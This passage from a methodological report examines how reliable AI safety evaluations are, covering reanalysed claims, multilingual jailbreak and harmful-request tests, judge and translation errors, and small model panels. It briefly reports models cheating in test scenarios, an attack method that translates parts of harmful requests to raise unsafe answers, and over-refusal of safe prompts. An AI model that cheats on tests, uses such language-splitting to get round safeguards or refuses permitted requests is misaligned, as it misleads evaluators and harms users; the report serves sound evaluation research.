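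The largest differences are reliable. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate is 62 points higher than Astra's, which is about six standard errors even if each scenario is treated as a single observation. The gap between Astra and Gemini 4 Neon is less certain. If Neon cheated about equally often in every scenario, comparing its 10 cheating runs in 125 with Astra's 1 in 125 gives a p-value of about 0.01. If Neon always cheated in two scenarios and never in the others, two scenarios would be far too few to show that it is more likely than Astra to cheat in new ones. The difference between 0.8% and 1.1% is too small to justify choosing one model over the other.

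### How often the conclusions held up

The reanalyses tested five published claims. OpenAI's claim about o1 held up only when OpenAI's internal tests were included. GSM-Symbolic scores still fell for 19 of 20 models, but fewer than half of the declines were individually significant, and their cause is in doubt. The evidence didn't support the claim that one attack was better than another, because the two success rates measured different things. The high success rate for political requests came mostly from requests that weren't clearly forbidden. New data partly contradicted the claim about sampling settings. None of the reanalyses showed that a published comparison had ranked two models in the wrong order.

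Four of the five claims therefore lost at least some of their support, but this isn't an estimate of how often safety comparisons fail. Researchers tend to recheck results that are prominent or look doubtful. Beyer et al. and Chouldechova et al. were both arguing that the field's measurements are unreliable, and they chose cases that illustrated this. Recalculations that confirm the original result are also less likely to be published.

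Selection can also work in the other direction, because the worst-documented comparisons can't be recalculated. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and omit the calculation from their released code. They had to run new experiments because the saved data from earlier ones weren't detailed enough. Beyer and colleagues found papers that tested only 40 to 159 prompts from larger sets, and many said little or nothing about how the prompts were chosen. Even if the five claims had been a random sample, four out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 99%.

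## What multilingual safety tests show about differences between languages

Testers can compare two models by giving both the same prompts and having one judge read all the answers. To compare two languages, they have to change the wording of the prompts, the judge has to read a different language, and the model may not understand the question. Each of these can create a gap between languages that is unrelated to the model's safety, in addition to any gap caused by sampling error.

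### Gaps in a ten-language test

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI institutes and offices, including those of Singapore, Japan, Kenya, France and the UK. They tested two openly downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages. The full set had 699 prompts per language: 251 jailbreak attempts, 148 prompts about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. A language model and human annotators both judged the answers, and the published rates use the human judgments where the two disagreed.

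On average across languages, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The rate was usually slightly higher in English than in other languages, but every language was within about 10 to 15 points of English.

A gap of that size on the full set is too large for the choice of prompts to explain. If the true rates were 90% in English and 80% in another language, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 4 points either way, even without pairing the prompts. Gaps of 3 or 4 points could easily be due to chance.

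Results for single categories are less precise. Jailbreak prompts produced the weakest results, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. At that rate, if the 251 prompts were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way for one language and about 9 for the difference between two. But the prompts cover only 16 kinds of attack. In French, both models gave acceptable answers to more than 90% of the prompts of one kind but only about 20% of another. If results for prompts of the same kind had a correlation of 0.1, the 6-point margin would grow to about 10 for predicting how the models handle new kinds of attack.

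The most surprising result was on privacy, where English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. Picking out the best of several languages tends to exaggerate the gap, an effect known as the winner's curse. If every language had a true rate of 80% and was tested on 148 independent prompts, the best of the nine others would still beat English by about 5 points on average. The 8-point gap is therefore weak evidence that English is worse, though the 14-point gap is harder to explain by luck.

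Most languages had only one run. The institutes repeated the test three times in English and twice in Japanese, and considered the results consistent enough to use one run. The tests in Cantonese (148 prompts) and Farsi (248 prompts) were shorter and didn't include jailbreaks, so their overall rates would look too good beside those of languages tested on the full set.

### Translated prompts

Giving a model the same prompts in two languages makes the comparison more precise only if the translations have the same meaning. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had native speakers rate 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations from MultiJail, a widely used set of harmful requests. The raters found 40 translations poor or unintelligible and noticeable problems in another 66, together 11% of the total. One Bengali translation changed a request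 for help to "hot-wire a car" into a request for help to warm it up, and a Chinese one changed a question about drugging someone's drink into one about secretly drinking it.

Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a prompt was in one language than expected. But severe mistranslations were about three times as common among the 50 most extreme prompts as chance would predict. Translation errors can also matter a great deal in a small pilot. At an 11% error rate, 50 translated prompts would include five or six flawed ones, and no model in the invented pilot gave more than five extra harmful answers in Swahili compared with English.

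Automated checks can find some of these errors. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) used a language model to translate seven test sets into 11 languages. A model from another developer then classified the safety prompts as harmful or benign. Of the prompts it classified as harmful in English, it classified 6.7% as benign after translation. However, its classifications matched the original labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts, so many of these changes may be its own mistakes. Its accuracy on the translations was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than on the English.

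Translators can also refuse to translate harmful requests. If testers drop the requests that were refused, the translated test may become milder than the original. Al Sahili and colleagues regenerated failed translations and recorded those they couldn't repair. They also found that 1.2% of the translations they checked were still in English.

Even a perfectly translated prompt can test something different in another country. One prompt in the joint test concerned copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese annotator worked in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired, so the request no longer involved breaking the law.

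### Judges that make different mistakes in different languages

In the joint test, the automated judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin answers. In four of the ten languages, they disagreed on 5% or less. If all the Japanese disagreements went the same way, relying on the judge would shift the Japanese rate by 19 points, more than the largest overall gap from English. Disagreements in opposite directions would partly cancel out, but the most common kind went in one direction. A model would open with a warning and then give harmful help, and the judge would accept the answer because of the warning.

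Some of the judge's mistakes were specific to a language. It recognised refusals in Farsi only when they came at the start of an answer, but Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation. It also accepted an English story about a man named Caleb who used illegal ammunition to defend his town, but rejected a similar Farsi story whose hero had an Afghan name.

Human labels avoid these mistakes but can introduce others. Each institute annotated up to three languages, usually with few annotators and little cross-checking, so a strict annotator could make a language look less safe. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, but the rest could come from the annotators.

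Zhang and colleagues had two people check 30 answers per language. Their average agreement with the automated judge (Cohen's kappa) was 0.96 in English and 0.73 in both Bengali and Chinese. Thirty answers are too few to rank languages by the judge's accuracy, and for most languages the checkers relied on Google Translate. On 9,450 answers, agreement among three automated judges ranged from 0.66 in Javanese to 0.80 in Korean, with English at 0.78. The judges' reliability therefore varies by language and isn't always highest in English.

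A company can use human labels to correct for a judge's bias, but it needs a separate correction for each language. Arawjo recommends 30 labels per system. If the company collected 30 labels for each of the invented pilot's 16 cells, it would need 480, more than half of the pilot's 800 answers, so it would be simpler to have people read them all.

### Answers that are neither safe nor unsafe

One French prompt in the joint test told the model to avoid subjects such as space travel, then asked it to decode a scrambled question about the first crewed Moon landing. The model decoded it as a question about the largest country in the world. The answer counted as acceptable, although the model had tried to comply and failed. A Telugu prompt asking whether a man was someone's father produced several paragraphs of gibberish in two languages. The institutes added a "not applicable" label during the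 exercise for such cases.

Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *MSTS*, separate answers that are "safe by design" from those that are "safe by accident" because the model misunderstood the request, asked for unnecessary clarification or produced nonsense. They tested models from 2024 on prompts that combined text with a picture. On the English prompts, the least safe model gave unsafe answers 14% of the time and was safe by accident 54% of the time. Excluding the answers that were safe by accident, about 30% were unsafe. A more capable version could therefore score much worse, even if it were no more likely to comply with the harmful requests it understood.

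How testers count ambiguous answers can affect comparisons between languages, because models misunderstand some languages more often than others. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave ten models 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages and used a separate label for ambiguous answers, including nonsensical ones. Qwen 1.5, a small model, gave unsafe answers 49.5% of the time and ambiguous ones 30% of the time. Leaving out the ambiguous answers would raise its unsafe rate to 71%. In Odia, 54% of its answers were ambiguous, so a comparison of Odia with another language could depend mostly on how testers count them.

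A model may also answer in a language other than the one being tested. In the joint test, one model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and most of the rest in Mandarin. Those results still show what a Cantonese speaker would receive, but they provide little evidence of how safely the model writes in Cantonese.

### Seventy-five prompts per language

In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The reported results cover 50 standard harmful requests and 25 with added context in each language. None of the 75 English answers was unsafe. In each of the other languages, between 5 and 8 answers were unsafe, or 35 of 375 overall (9.3%). Gaikwad reports a one-sided p-value of 0.0013 for the difference between English and the other languages combined.

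That calculation treats all the answers as independent, although the same 75 requests appear in every language. The conclusion still holds after correcting for this. If language made no difference, each failure would be equally likely to occur in any of the six languages. The chance that none of the 35 failures occurred in English would then be less than 0.2%, however many requests failed in more than one language.

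The judge is a bigger concern, because a small language model labelled the answers and no native speaker checked them. If it wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless answers in the other five languages and none in English, a model that gave only harmless answers in all six would get the same result.

Gaikwad also excluded 25 copyright requests because they turned out to measure ability. The model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. The exclusion was sensible, but it removed a category in which English would probably have looked worse.

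The results for individual languages are very imprecise. The model gave unsafe answers to 6 of the 25 contextual requests in Yoruba, or 24%, with a 95% interval from 11.5% to 43.4%. The difference between 5 unsafe answers in Tagalog and 8 in Swahili could easily be due to chance. Gaikwad describes the experiment as an existence proof and puts little weight on any single percentage.

Al Sahili and colleagues tested the same model as Gaikwad, using different prompts, different translations and a different judge, and found a similar pattern. On 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, Llama refused 97.5% in English, 86.4% in Hindi, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. The drop from English was significant in 9 of 11 languages. This makes it much less likely that Gaikwad's result came only from a faulty judge.

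The pattern didn't hold for every model or every kind of prompt. Qwen2.5 7B refused unsafe prompts about equally often in most languages, but it wrongly refused 13% to 24% of safe prompts in languages other than English, compared with 6.4% in English. On 90 adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request, Llama refused 56.7% in Bengali and 28.9% in English. The disguise may work less well in translation, but the experiment isn't enough to confirm this.

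### A pilot gap that depended on how the testers counted

In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that mix languages. They split each harmful request into the requested action, such as "write a script", and the harmful content, such as "exploit vulnerabilities". They then translated one part and left the rest in English, so their comparisons show which part matters more but not which language is safer.

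In a pilot with Google's Gemini, translating the harmful content produced unsafe answers more often than translating the instruction. The gap was 13.2 points among 53 requests whose two versions had different numbers of translated pieces (p = 0.039), and zero among another 38 whose versions had equal numbers. The number of pieces could explain the gap, but this comparison doesn't prove that it does.

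The evidence for this was weak. The 13.2-point gap came from nine discordant requests, eight in one direction and one in the other. The difference between the two groups had a standard error of about 8.4 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.12. The result also depended on counting a request as unsafe if either of its two answers was unsafe. With only the first answer counted, the gaps were 5.7 and 7.9 points. For refusals, the group with equal numbers of pieces had the larger gap.

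Zhou and colleagues used the pilot cautiously, keeping the number of pieces equal in their main comparisons without treating it as a proven cause. They sampled 300 harmful requests and analysed the 190 that passed their checks in all nine combinations of English, Chinese and Spanish. These checks removed every copyright request and all but 3 of the 20 about chemical or biological harm, so the results provide almost no evidence about those subjects.

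The main study had six planned tests. Four compared how often Gemini and DeepSeek refused when the instruction was in Chinese or Spanish with how often they refused when the harmful content was in that language. Three of the differences were 5.3 points and the fourth was −0.5. The three larger ones had p-values of 0.013 to 0.021, but none was significant after a Holm correction. For DeepSeek, the difference was 5.8 points larger in Spanish than in Chinese, and this planned result was still significant after the correction.

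The researchers then added two models. One of them, Mistral Small 4, refused 13.7 percentage points more often when the instruction was in Spanish than when the harmful content was. The two versions led to different outcomes on 30 requests, and on 28 of those the model refused only the version with the Spanish instruction. The difference remained statistically significant after correction for 12 tests across all four models, and it was 12.1 points with a second judge. It was the largest of eight such differences, so it is probably somewhat exaggerated, but a split of 28 to 2 is very unlikely to be chance. The added models answered the same 190 requests as the first two, so the finding still needs to be tested on new requests.

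In the study's rough comparison of languages, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral gave unsafe answers to a larger share of requests when both parts were in Spanish or Chinese, with only the connecting words in English, than when both parts were in English. Gemini's rate rose from 3.2% in English to 10.1% in Spanish and 11.1% in Chinese, DeepSeek's from 2.1% to 8.9% and 5.8%, and Mistral's from 11.1% to 21.6% and 23.7%. GPT-5.4-mini gave no unsafe answers in any of the three versions.

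Switching judges affected the pilot's overall rates more than its comparisons. With a different judge, Gemini's unsafe rate rose from 6.4% to 17.4%, but the estimated effect of translating the harmful content changed only from 11.5 to 9.9 points. A strict judge has little effect on a comparison if it is equally strict on both sides. The Japanese and Telugu disagreements in the joint test show why testers can't assume that a judge is equally strict across languages.

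### Models that are less safe in English

In the largest of these studies, Zhang and colleagues found that the usual pattern reverses for some models. They gave MultiJail's 315 requests to 16 models in ten languages. They ran most models at several randomness settings, making 61 configurations, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each configuration, about 1.9 million in total.

The researchers chose ten answers per prompt after simulating data with a single underlying safety trait. With one answer per prompt, that trait accounted for only 24% of the variation, because chance differences between answers mostly obscured it. With ten, it accounted for 73%. In the real data, models switched between safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt more often in languages with less training data. A single run is therefore least reliable in those languages, and testers often have the least evidence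 about them.

Their statistical model extends item response theory, used earlier to shorten benchmarks. The probability that model j answers prompt i safely in language L is

1/(1 + exp(−α_i[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])).

θ is the model's general safety, and δ is the model's adjustment for that language. The difficulty terms are β for the prompt in English, γ for the language in general, and τ for any extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. α is the prompt's discrimination, as in the basic form.

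If every Swahili prompt is harder, the data alone can't show whether the cause is the language or a problem with every translation. The researchers therefore chose 40 anchor prompts that seemed to work similarly in every language and assumed that their τ values were close to zero. In a simulation where half of all prompts had a language-specific shift of realistic size, 27% of the chosen anchors were wrong. The anchors can help find suspicious prompts, but they can't prove that a translation is equivalent.

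The main finding also appears in the raw rates, so it doesn't depend on the anchors. English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. At the standard setting, it was the least safe for 6 of the 16 models, when chance alone would produce one or two. The 22 configurations included every Grok and DeepSeek configuration and two of Claude's five. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

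Across all its configurations, Grok gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% of the time in Bengali. That gap would be more than three standard errors even if all the answers to a given prompt in one language were identical. Misunderstanding does not explain the gap either. An automated check found that Grok had failed to understand 2.2% of the prompts the check covered, and removing those cases changed the rates by less than one point.

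On a second set of prompts, English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok configurations in that group. So it is fairly clear that some models are less safe in English, though less clear which ones.

The reversal also suggests that harm rates, like the accuracy scores in *DEPART*, depend on particular combinations of model and language.

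### Gaps hidden by averages

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) compares each model's safety score on 670 English prompts with its score on 2,680 prompts in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. A refusal scores 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5, and full compliance 0. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four languages.

This understates the gap because English is included in both scores. With equal numbers of prompts per language, the average for the other three is

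(4 × 0.53 − 0.65)/3 = 0.49.

The gap between English and the other languages is therefore about 0.16, or a third larger. Even if the three translations of a prompt always got the same score, this gap would be about six standard errors, so the choice of prompts can't explain it. But a single automated judge scored every answer, so some of the gap could come from the judge.

The average of 0.49 could hide a much worse score in one language. If Gemini scored 0.65 in both Spanish and Portuguese, as it did in English, its Japanese score would have to be 0.17 to produce the published average. A company launching in Japan would need the Japanese score, which the comparison doesn't give.

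Two of the 14 models scored 1.00 because their providers' filters blocked every prompt. Of the other 12, seven scored lower on the full set than in English, two scored the same, and three (GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models) scored slightly higher. The average drop for the 12 was only 0.03, or about 0.04 after removing English from the combined score, but Gemini's drop was large.

A summary statistic can also make languages look less consistent than they are. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that answers to the same prompt received the same safety label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. Requiring all 12 labels to match is very strict. If each language independently had about an 84% chance of receiving a prompt's usual label, all 12 would match about that rarely. Mistakes by the judge would break many of these matches even if the model behaved consistently. The paper's separate consistency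 scores for individual models are higher, ranging from 58% to 85%.

### English and Swahili in the invented pilot

In the invented pilot, the four models gave 15 harmful answers out of 200 in English and 29 out of 200 in Swahili. If all the answers were independent, a standard test would give a p-value of about 0.025. But the company would probably compare English with all three other languages. The Holm correction would then require a p-value below about 0.017, so the Swahili result would not be significant.

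As with models A and D, the result also depends on which prompts the models failed on. If each model that failed on a prompt in English also failed on it in Swahili, and the 14 extra Swahili failures were on 14 different prompts, a clustered paired test would give a p-value far below 0.001. If the failures in each language were concentrated on as few prompts as possible, with no overlap between the languages, the p-value would be about 0.23.

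All four models had their highest count in Swahili, but this may strengthen the case less than it seems to, because the models received the same translations. A few badly translated prompts could raise all four counts, and so could a judge that misreads Swahili. If each model's worst language were random and unrelated to the others', all four would agree only one time in 64, but these shared errors could make agreement more likely.

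Before postponing the launch, the company should therefore ask a Swahili speaker to read the 29 harmful answers and their prompts. The speaker should also read a random sample of the answers that passed, because the judge may have missed some harmful ones. If the failures are real, any retest should use prompts written in Swahili, not translated ones.

### Which differences recur

The best-supported finding is that many models give more harmful answers, or refuse fewer harmful requests, outside English. This pattern appeared in the joint test with human labels, in two separate tests of Llama 3.1 8B, and in seven of the 12 informative comparisons in *AIR-BENCH Live*. Three of the four models that Zhou and colleagues tested also gave more unsafe answers when most of the request was in Chinese or Spanish. These tests used different prompts, translations and judges, so a flaw in one test can't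 explain all the results.

There is also good evidence, mainly from the two sets of prompts that Zhang and colleagues used, that the direction of the safety difference between languages varies by model. They found DeepSeek least safe in English, but tests with mixed-language prompts gave the opposite result. The studies may have tested different versions of the model, and mixed-language prompts may not have the same effect as fully translated ones.

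No language was consistently the least safe. Llama refused the fewest unsafe XSTest prompts in Turkish, while Grok was safest in Bengali. In the joint test, Japanese and Korean were among the languages where models were most vulnerable to jailbreaks, although both have plenty of training data. A company can't judge how safe a model will be in a language from the amount of training data alone.

The more specific findings have much less support. The 24% rate in Yoruba comes from six answers that no Yoruba speaker checked. The finding that models are weaker on privacy in English comes from 148 prompts and two models. The finding that Mistral is sensitive to which part of a Spanish prompt is translated has stronger statistical support, but only from one set of requests. Each finding justifies another test, but none is enough to decide where to launch a service.

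## What a handful of models can show about models in general

In the invented pilot, all four models gave more harmful answers in Swahili than in English. Even if the company ruled out bad translations and a biased judge and tested thousands of new prompts, it would still have only four models from which to generalize about language models. How much the company could learn from those four depends on how much models differ from one another.

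Researchers who study animals face the same problem, with animals in place of models and recorded sounds in place of prompts. *Bioacoustic Field Research*, a guide to experiments that play recorded calls to primates, points out that testing one animal 20 times with each of two sounds gives a sample size of 1, not 20. Playing the same two recordings to 40 animals shows only how the animals react to those two recordings.

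### Models as the whole subject or as a sample

Statisticians call models a fixed effect if the claim covers only the models tested. They call them a random effect if, as *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains for experiments in psychology, researchers treat them as a sample from a larger population and want to generalise to it. Either choice can be right, but they lead to different error terms. Suppose testers measure the gap between Swahili and English for K models that all answer the same n prompts. The variance of the average gap is

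τ²/K + ω²/n + σ²/(Kn).

Here τ² is the variance of the true gap from model to model, ω² is the variance from prompt to prompt that all the models share, for instance because of a bad translation, and σ² is the remaining noise. The τ² term is unnecessary for a claim about only these K models, as is the ω² term for a claim about only these n prompts. All three terms are necessary for a claim about other models and other prompts.

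The table uses the invented pilot's overall harm rates in the two languages. It assumes that the true gap has a standard deviation of 5 points across models, and that 17% of the variance from prompts and noise is shared across models.

| Models | Prompts | Standard error for these models only | Standard error for models in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 3.8 points | 4.6 points |
| 4 | 500 | 1.2 points | 2.8 points |
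| 4 | 5,000 | 0.4 points | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 50 | 2.9 points | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 500 | 0.9 points | 1.4 points |

With four models, the standard error for models in general cannot fall below 2.5 points, however many prompts the testers add. Testing twenty models with 500 prompts each gives a much smaller standard error than testing four with 5,000, and requires half as many answers. Four models are even less informative than the table suggests, because the testers also have to estimate τ from them. A 95% interval then extends 3.18 standard errors either side instead of 1.96, which is about 8 points either side even with 5,000 prompts.

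*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes the same ceiling in medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment. One planned trial had 20 midwifery teams in each arm and hoped to raise breastfeeding rates from 40% to 50%. Assigning women individually would have required 385 per arm. To check whether 20 teams are enough, the researchers multiply 385 by the correlation between women in the same team. If that correlation is 0.07, the result is 27, which is more than the 20 teams available, so the trial can't reach 80% power however many women each team recruits.

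The same check applies to a claim such as "open models are more harmful than closed ones". Distinguishing a 5% harm rate from a 10% one takes about 430 independent answers per group. If true harm rates within each group have a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation between answers from the same model is about 0.013. Multiplying 430 by 0.013 gives 5.6, so the comparison needs at least six models in each group, even with unlimited prompts.

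### What four models can prove

If language made no difference, each model would be equally likely to do worse in Swahili or in English. The chance that all four would do worse in the same language is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. This is the lowest p-value that an exact two-sided sign test can give with four models, even if every model refused everything in English and nothing in Swahili. The exact two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also takes the sizes of the gaps into account, has the same minimum.

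As with discordant prompts in a paired test, at least six models must all agree to pass the 5% threshold. If one model goes the other way, the panel needs nine in total. A company that compares English with three other languages and applies a Holm correction needs seven models in full agreement to pass the first threshold.

A t-test on the same four models looks much more convincing. The gaps are 4, 6, 10 and 8 percentage points, with an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 2.6. The standard error is 2.6/√4, or 1.3 points, which gives t = 5.4 and a p-value of about 0.012. This result assumes that the four models are independent random draws from the population of interest and that gaps in that population follow a normal distribution. Companies don't choose their shortlists at random, and four values are too few to check whether the distribution is normal.

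The p-value is low mainly because the four gaps are so similar. If all the failures were independent, sampling error alone would typically give the gaps a standard deviation of about 6.2 points, and with that much spread the same average gap would have a p-value of about 0.11. The similarity could be luck, or it could come from the shared prompts and translations, in which case the t-test would still count it as evidence about models. The test omits the ω²/n term in the variance formula.

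The test clustered by prompt, used earlier to compare the two languages, leaves out τ²/K instead. Running both tests is better than running one, but *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* warns that separate analyses by participant and by stimulus still don't keep the false-positive rate at its stated level. A hierarchical model with random effects for both prompts and models includes both terms, but with four models its estimate of τ depends heavily on the prior.

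### Correlations across ten models

Some general claims relate two properties of models, such as whether more capable models are safer. Each model then provides only one data point. If ten models show a correlation of 0.5, the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.19 to 0.86, so the data are compatible with a weak negative relationship or a very strong positive one. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes about 29 models.

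Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, compiled public evidence on ten models, including scores for general capability and for resistance to 100 attack attempts. They report that the interval for the correlation between the two scores includes both negative and positive values. The rounded scores in their table give a correlation of 0.23, with an interval from −0.47 to 0.75. Removing Phi-4 lowers the correlation to 0.04, and removing DeepSeek V3.2 raises it to 0.43.

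More than ten models would help, but this panel's capability scores also run only from 0.86 to 0.92, which leaves little variation to relate to other measures. Ulurmak and Kurban chose the models by hand, and only two of the ten scores for 100 attempts came directly from public reports; the rest were estimated. They rightly call the audit exploratory and don't draw a conclusion about capability and safety from it.

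### Language gaps in 30 models

In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) tested whether 30 models would use workplace software tools to carry out unethical requests, such as filtering out female job applicants. They wrote 108 scenarios in Portuguese, had a language model translate them into four other languages, and added several kinds of social pressure. They used two system prompts, only one of which told the models to refuse harmful requests. The study had 194,400 trials, but its main language tests use one number per model, the difference between that model's harmful-action rates in English and another language.

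The table shows how many of the 30 models had a higher, lower or equal rate compared with English. The p-values come from one-sided Wilcoxon tests with a Holm correction.

| Language | Told to refuse: higher / lower / equal | p-value | Not told to refuse: higher / lower / equal | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 14 / 4 / 12 | 0.006 | 18 / 8 / 4 | 0.035 |
| Portuguese | 14 / 5 / 11 | 0.007 | 13 / 11 / 6 | 0.18 |
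| Spanish | 10 / 8 / 12 | 0.37 | 22 / 4 / 4 | 0.003 |
| Mandarin | 7 / 9 / 14 | 0.46 | 19 / 7 / 4 | 0.16 |

The Mandarin results show that a conclusion can depend on whether the analysis pools the models or compares them one by one. When the system prompt told models to refuse, the models that did better in Mandarin than in English outnumbered those that did worse. But the average harmful-action rate was about 3.0% in Mandarin and 1.4% in English, so a pooled analysis would suggest that Mandarin was twice as dangerous. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, made 43% of the panel's substantive tool calls in Mandarin under that prompt.

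The Hindi and Portuguese results under the same prompt don't depend on any one model. Bonás and colleagues repeated the tests 30 times, leaving out a different model each time, and the p-values never rose above about 0.011. The Hindi result without the instruction to refuse is weaker. Its p-value rose from 0.035 to 0.061 when they left out one particular model, and a two-sided test would roughly double the original value. A two-sided test seems more appropriate, since some models are less safe in English.

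Even 30 models are too few to divide into small groups. When Bonás and colleagues split them into four price tiers of six to nine models, no language difference within a tier was significant after correction. In the cheapest tier, seven of nine models did worse in Hindi, but the corrected p-value was 0.094.

### Models that share a developer or a base model

These tests treat the 30 models as independent, but Alibaba made eight of them and OpenAI seven. Models from one developer often share training data and safety methods, and some are versions of the same base model. If the language gaps had a correlation of 0.5 between models from the same developer, the panel's average gap would be about as precise as the average from 10 independent models. The true correlation could be higher or lower.

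Evidence from other tasks suggests that related models behave alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. On the other, with 349 models, this agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for those with the same base architecture.

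Choosing models from different companies doesn't fully solve this. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event raises every forecaster's error.

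How similar models are also depends on what the test measures. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by how much adding them to a prompt changed a model's response. The rankings were almost unrelated between most pairs of models, with correlations such as 0.12 and −0.04. The exception was o3 and GPT-4o mini, both from OpenAI, whose rankings had a correlation of 0.44.

A few unusual or nearly identical models can also create a pattern that looks general. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from differences in overall skill, the main pattern was a preference for particular answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama 3.2 1B. Ali traced most of the remaining structure to that same model and two pairs of nearly identical models.

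One remedy is to resample whole model families instead of single models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used this kind of bootstrap for most of their confidence intervals in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which tested 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. They found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked models differently, which agrees with the earlier comparison of test suites on 26 small models. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The difference in average correlation was 0.15, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.23.

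These intervals may still be too narrow, because the study counts successive generations, such as Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5, as separate families. The 53 models come from only 15 developers. Methods that allow for clusters also become unreliable when there are few clusters. According to *GYROval* (2026), tests designed to give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time on panels of 11 to 20 models. It cites a standard minimum of about 50 clusters, but Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, says no single cutoff works for every design.

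### Findings that go out of date

A claim about models in general usually covers future models, which no panel can sample. Researchers can at least check whether a finding held as models changed. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately on 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later. Eight of their nine main results held in both groups. The ninth had the same direction in both, but with half as many models, its intervals no longer excluded zero.

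The same product name can also refer to different systems over time. Lin cites evidence that GPT-4's performance on several tasks changed substantially between March and June 2023. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that a provider can change a model's weights, system prompt, filters or tools without changing its name. Evaluators therefore need to report the exact version and the date of testing with each safety result. A company that relies on an old result is assuming that later updates haven't affected safety.

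### When a company needs to know about only one model

A company choosing a model may only need to know whether A is safer than D, or whether A needs a filter in Swahili. Neither question involves a population of models, so the company can drop τ²/K from the variance. Lin similarly recommends that researchers studying very few models limit their conclusions to those models and generalise across questions instead.

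*Lumen-bench* shows how little we can infer about a particular model from a general finding. When told to refuse harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B took the harmful action in 1.2% of English cases and 40.2% of Hindi ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro never took it in any language, and it completed all 110 legitimate tasks used to check whether models could operate the tools. A company considering Gemini 3.1 Pro should give that model's results more weight than the panel's gap between English and Hindi. But no harmful actions across 108 independent scenarios would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 2.7%.

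A small pilot is still inadequate when the question is narrowed to one model. In the invented pilot, model A gave 2 harmful answers in English and 4 in Swahili. However these overlap across prompts, a paired test would give a p-value of at least 0.5. The company doesn't need to test more models to answer this narrower question, but it still needs many more prompts.

The reply fails when the decision covers systems the company hasn't tested. A rule against using any language model in Swahili and a decision to build a Swahili filter before choosing a model both depend on a claim about models in general. A company that shrinks its estimate of A's harm rate toward the average of the other models is assuming that A resembles them. If the provider replaces A with a new version, the company has to test that version or have evidence about how much harm rates change between versions. One test of the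 old version can't provide that evidence.

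## What happened when pilots were followed by larger studies

Comparing a small study with a larger study of the same question is the most direct way to learn how far the small one can mislead. Medicine has the most evidence of this kind because researchers usually test a new treatment in a small trial before running a large one.

### Planning a trial from a pilot result

Clinical researchers have long used pilots to estimate how well a treatment works, and then used that estimate to decide whether a full trial is worthwhile and how many patients it needs. Kraemer, Mintz and colleagues (2006) warned in *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations* that this practice is likely to lead researchers to abandon studies worth running and to make the studies they do run too small.

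The arithmetic is simple for a standardised effect, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Leon, Davis and Kraemer (2011), in *The role and interpretation of pilot studies in clinical research*, give an approximate 95% confidence interval for a measured effect d:

d ± 4/√N,

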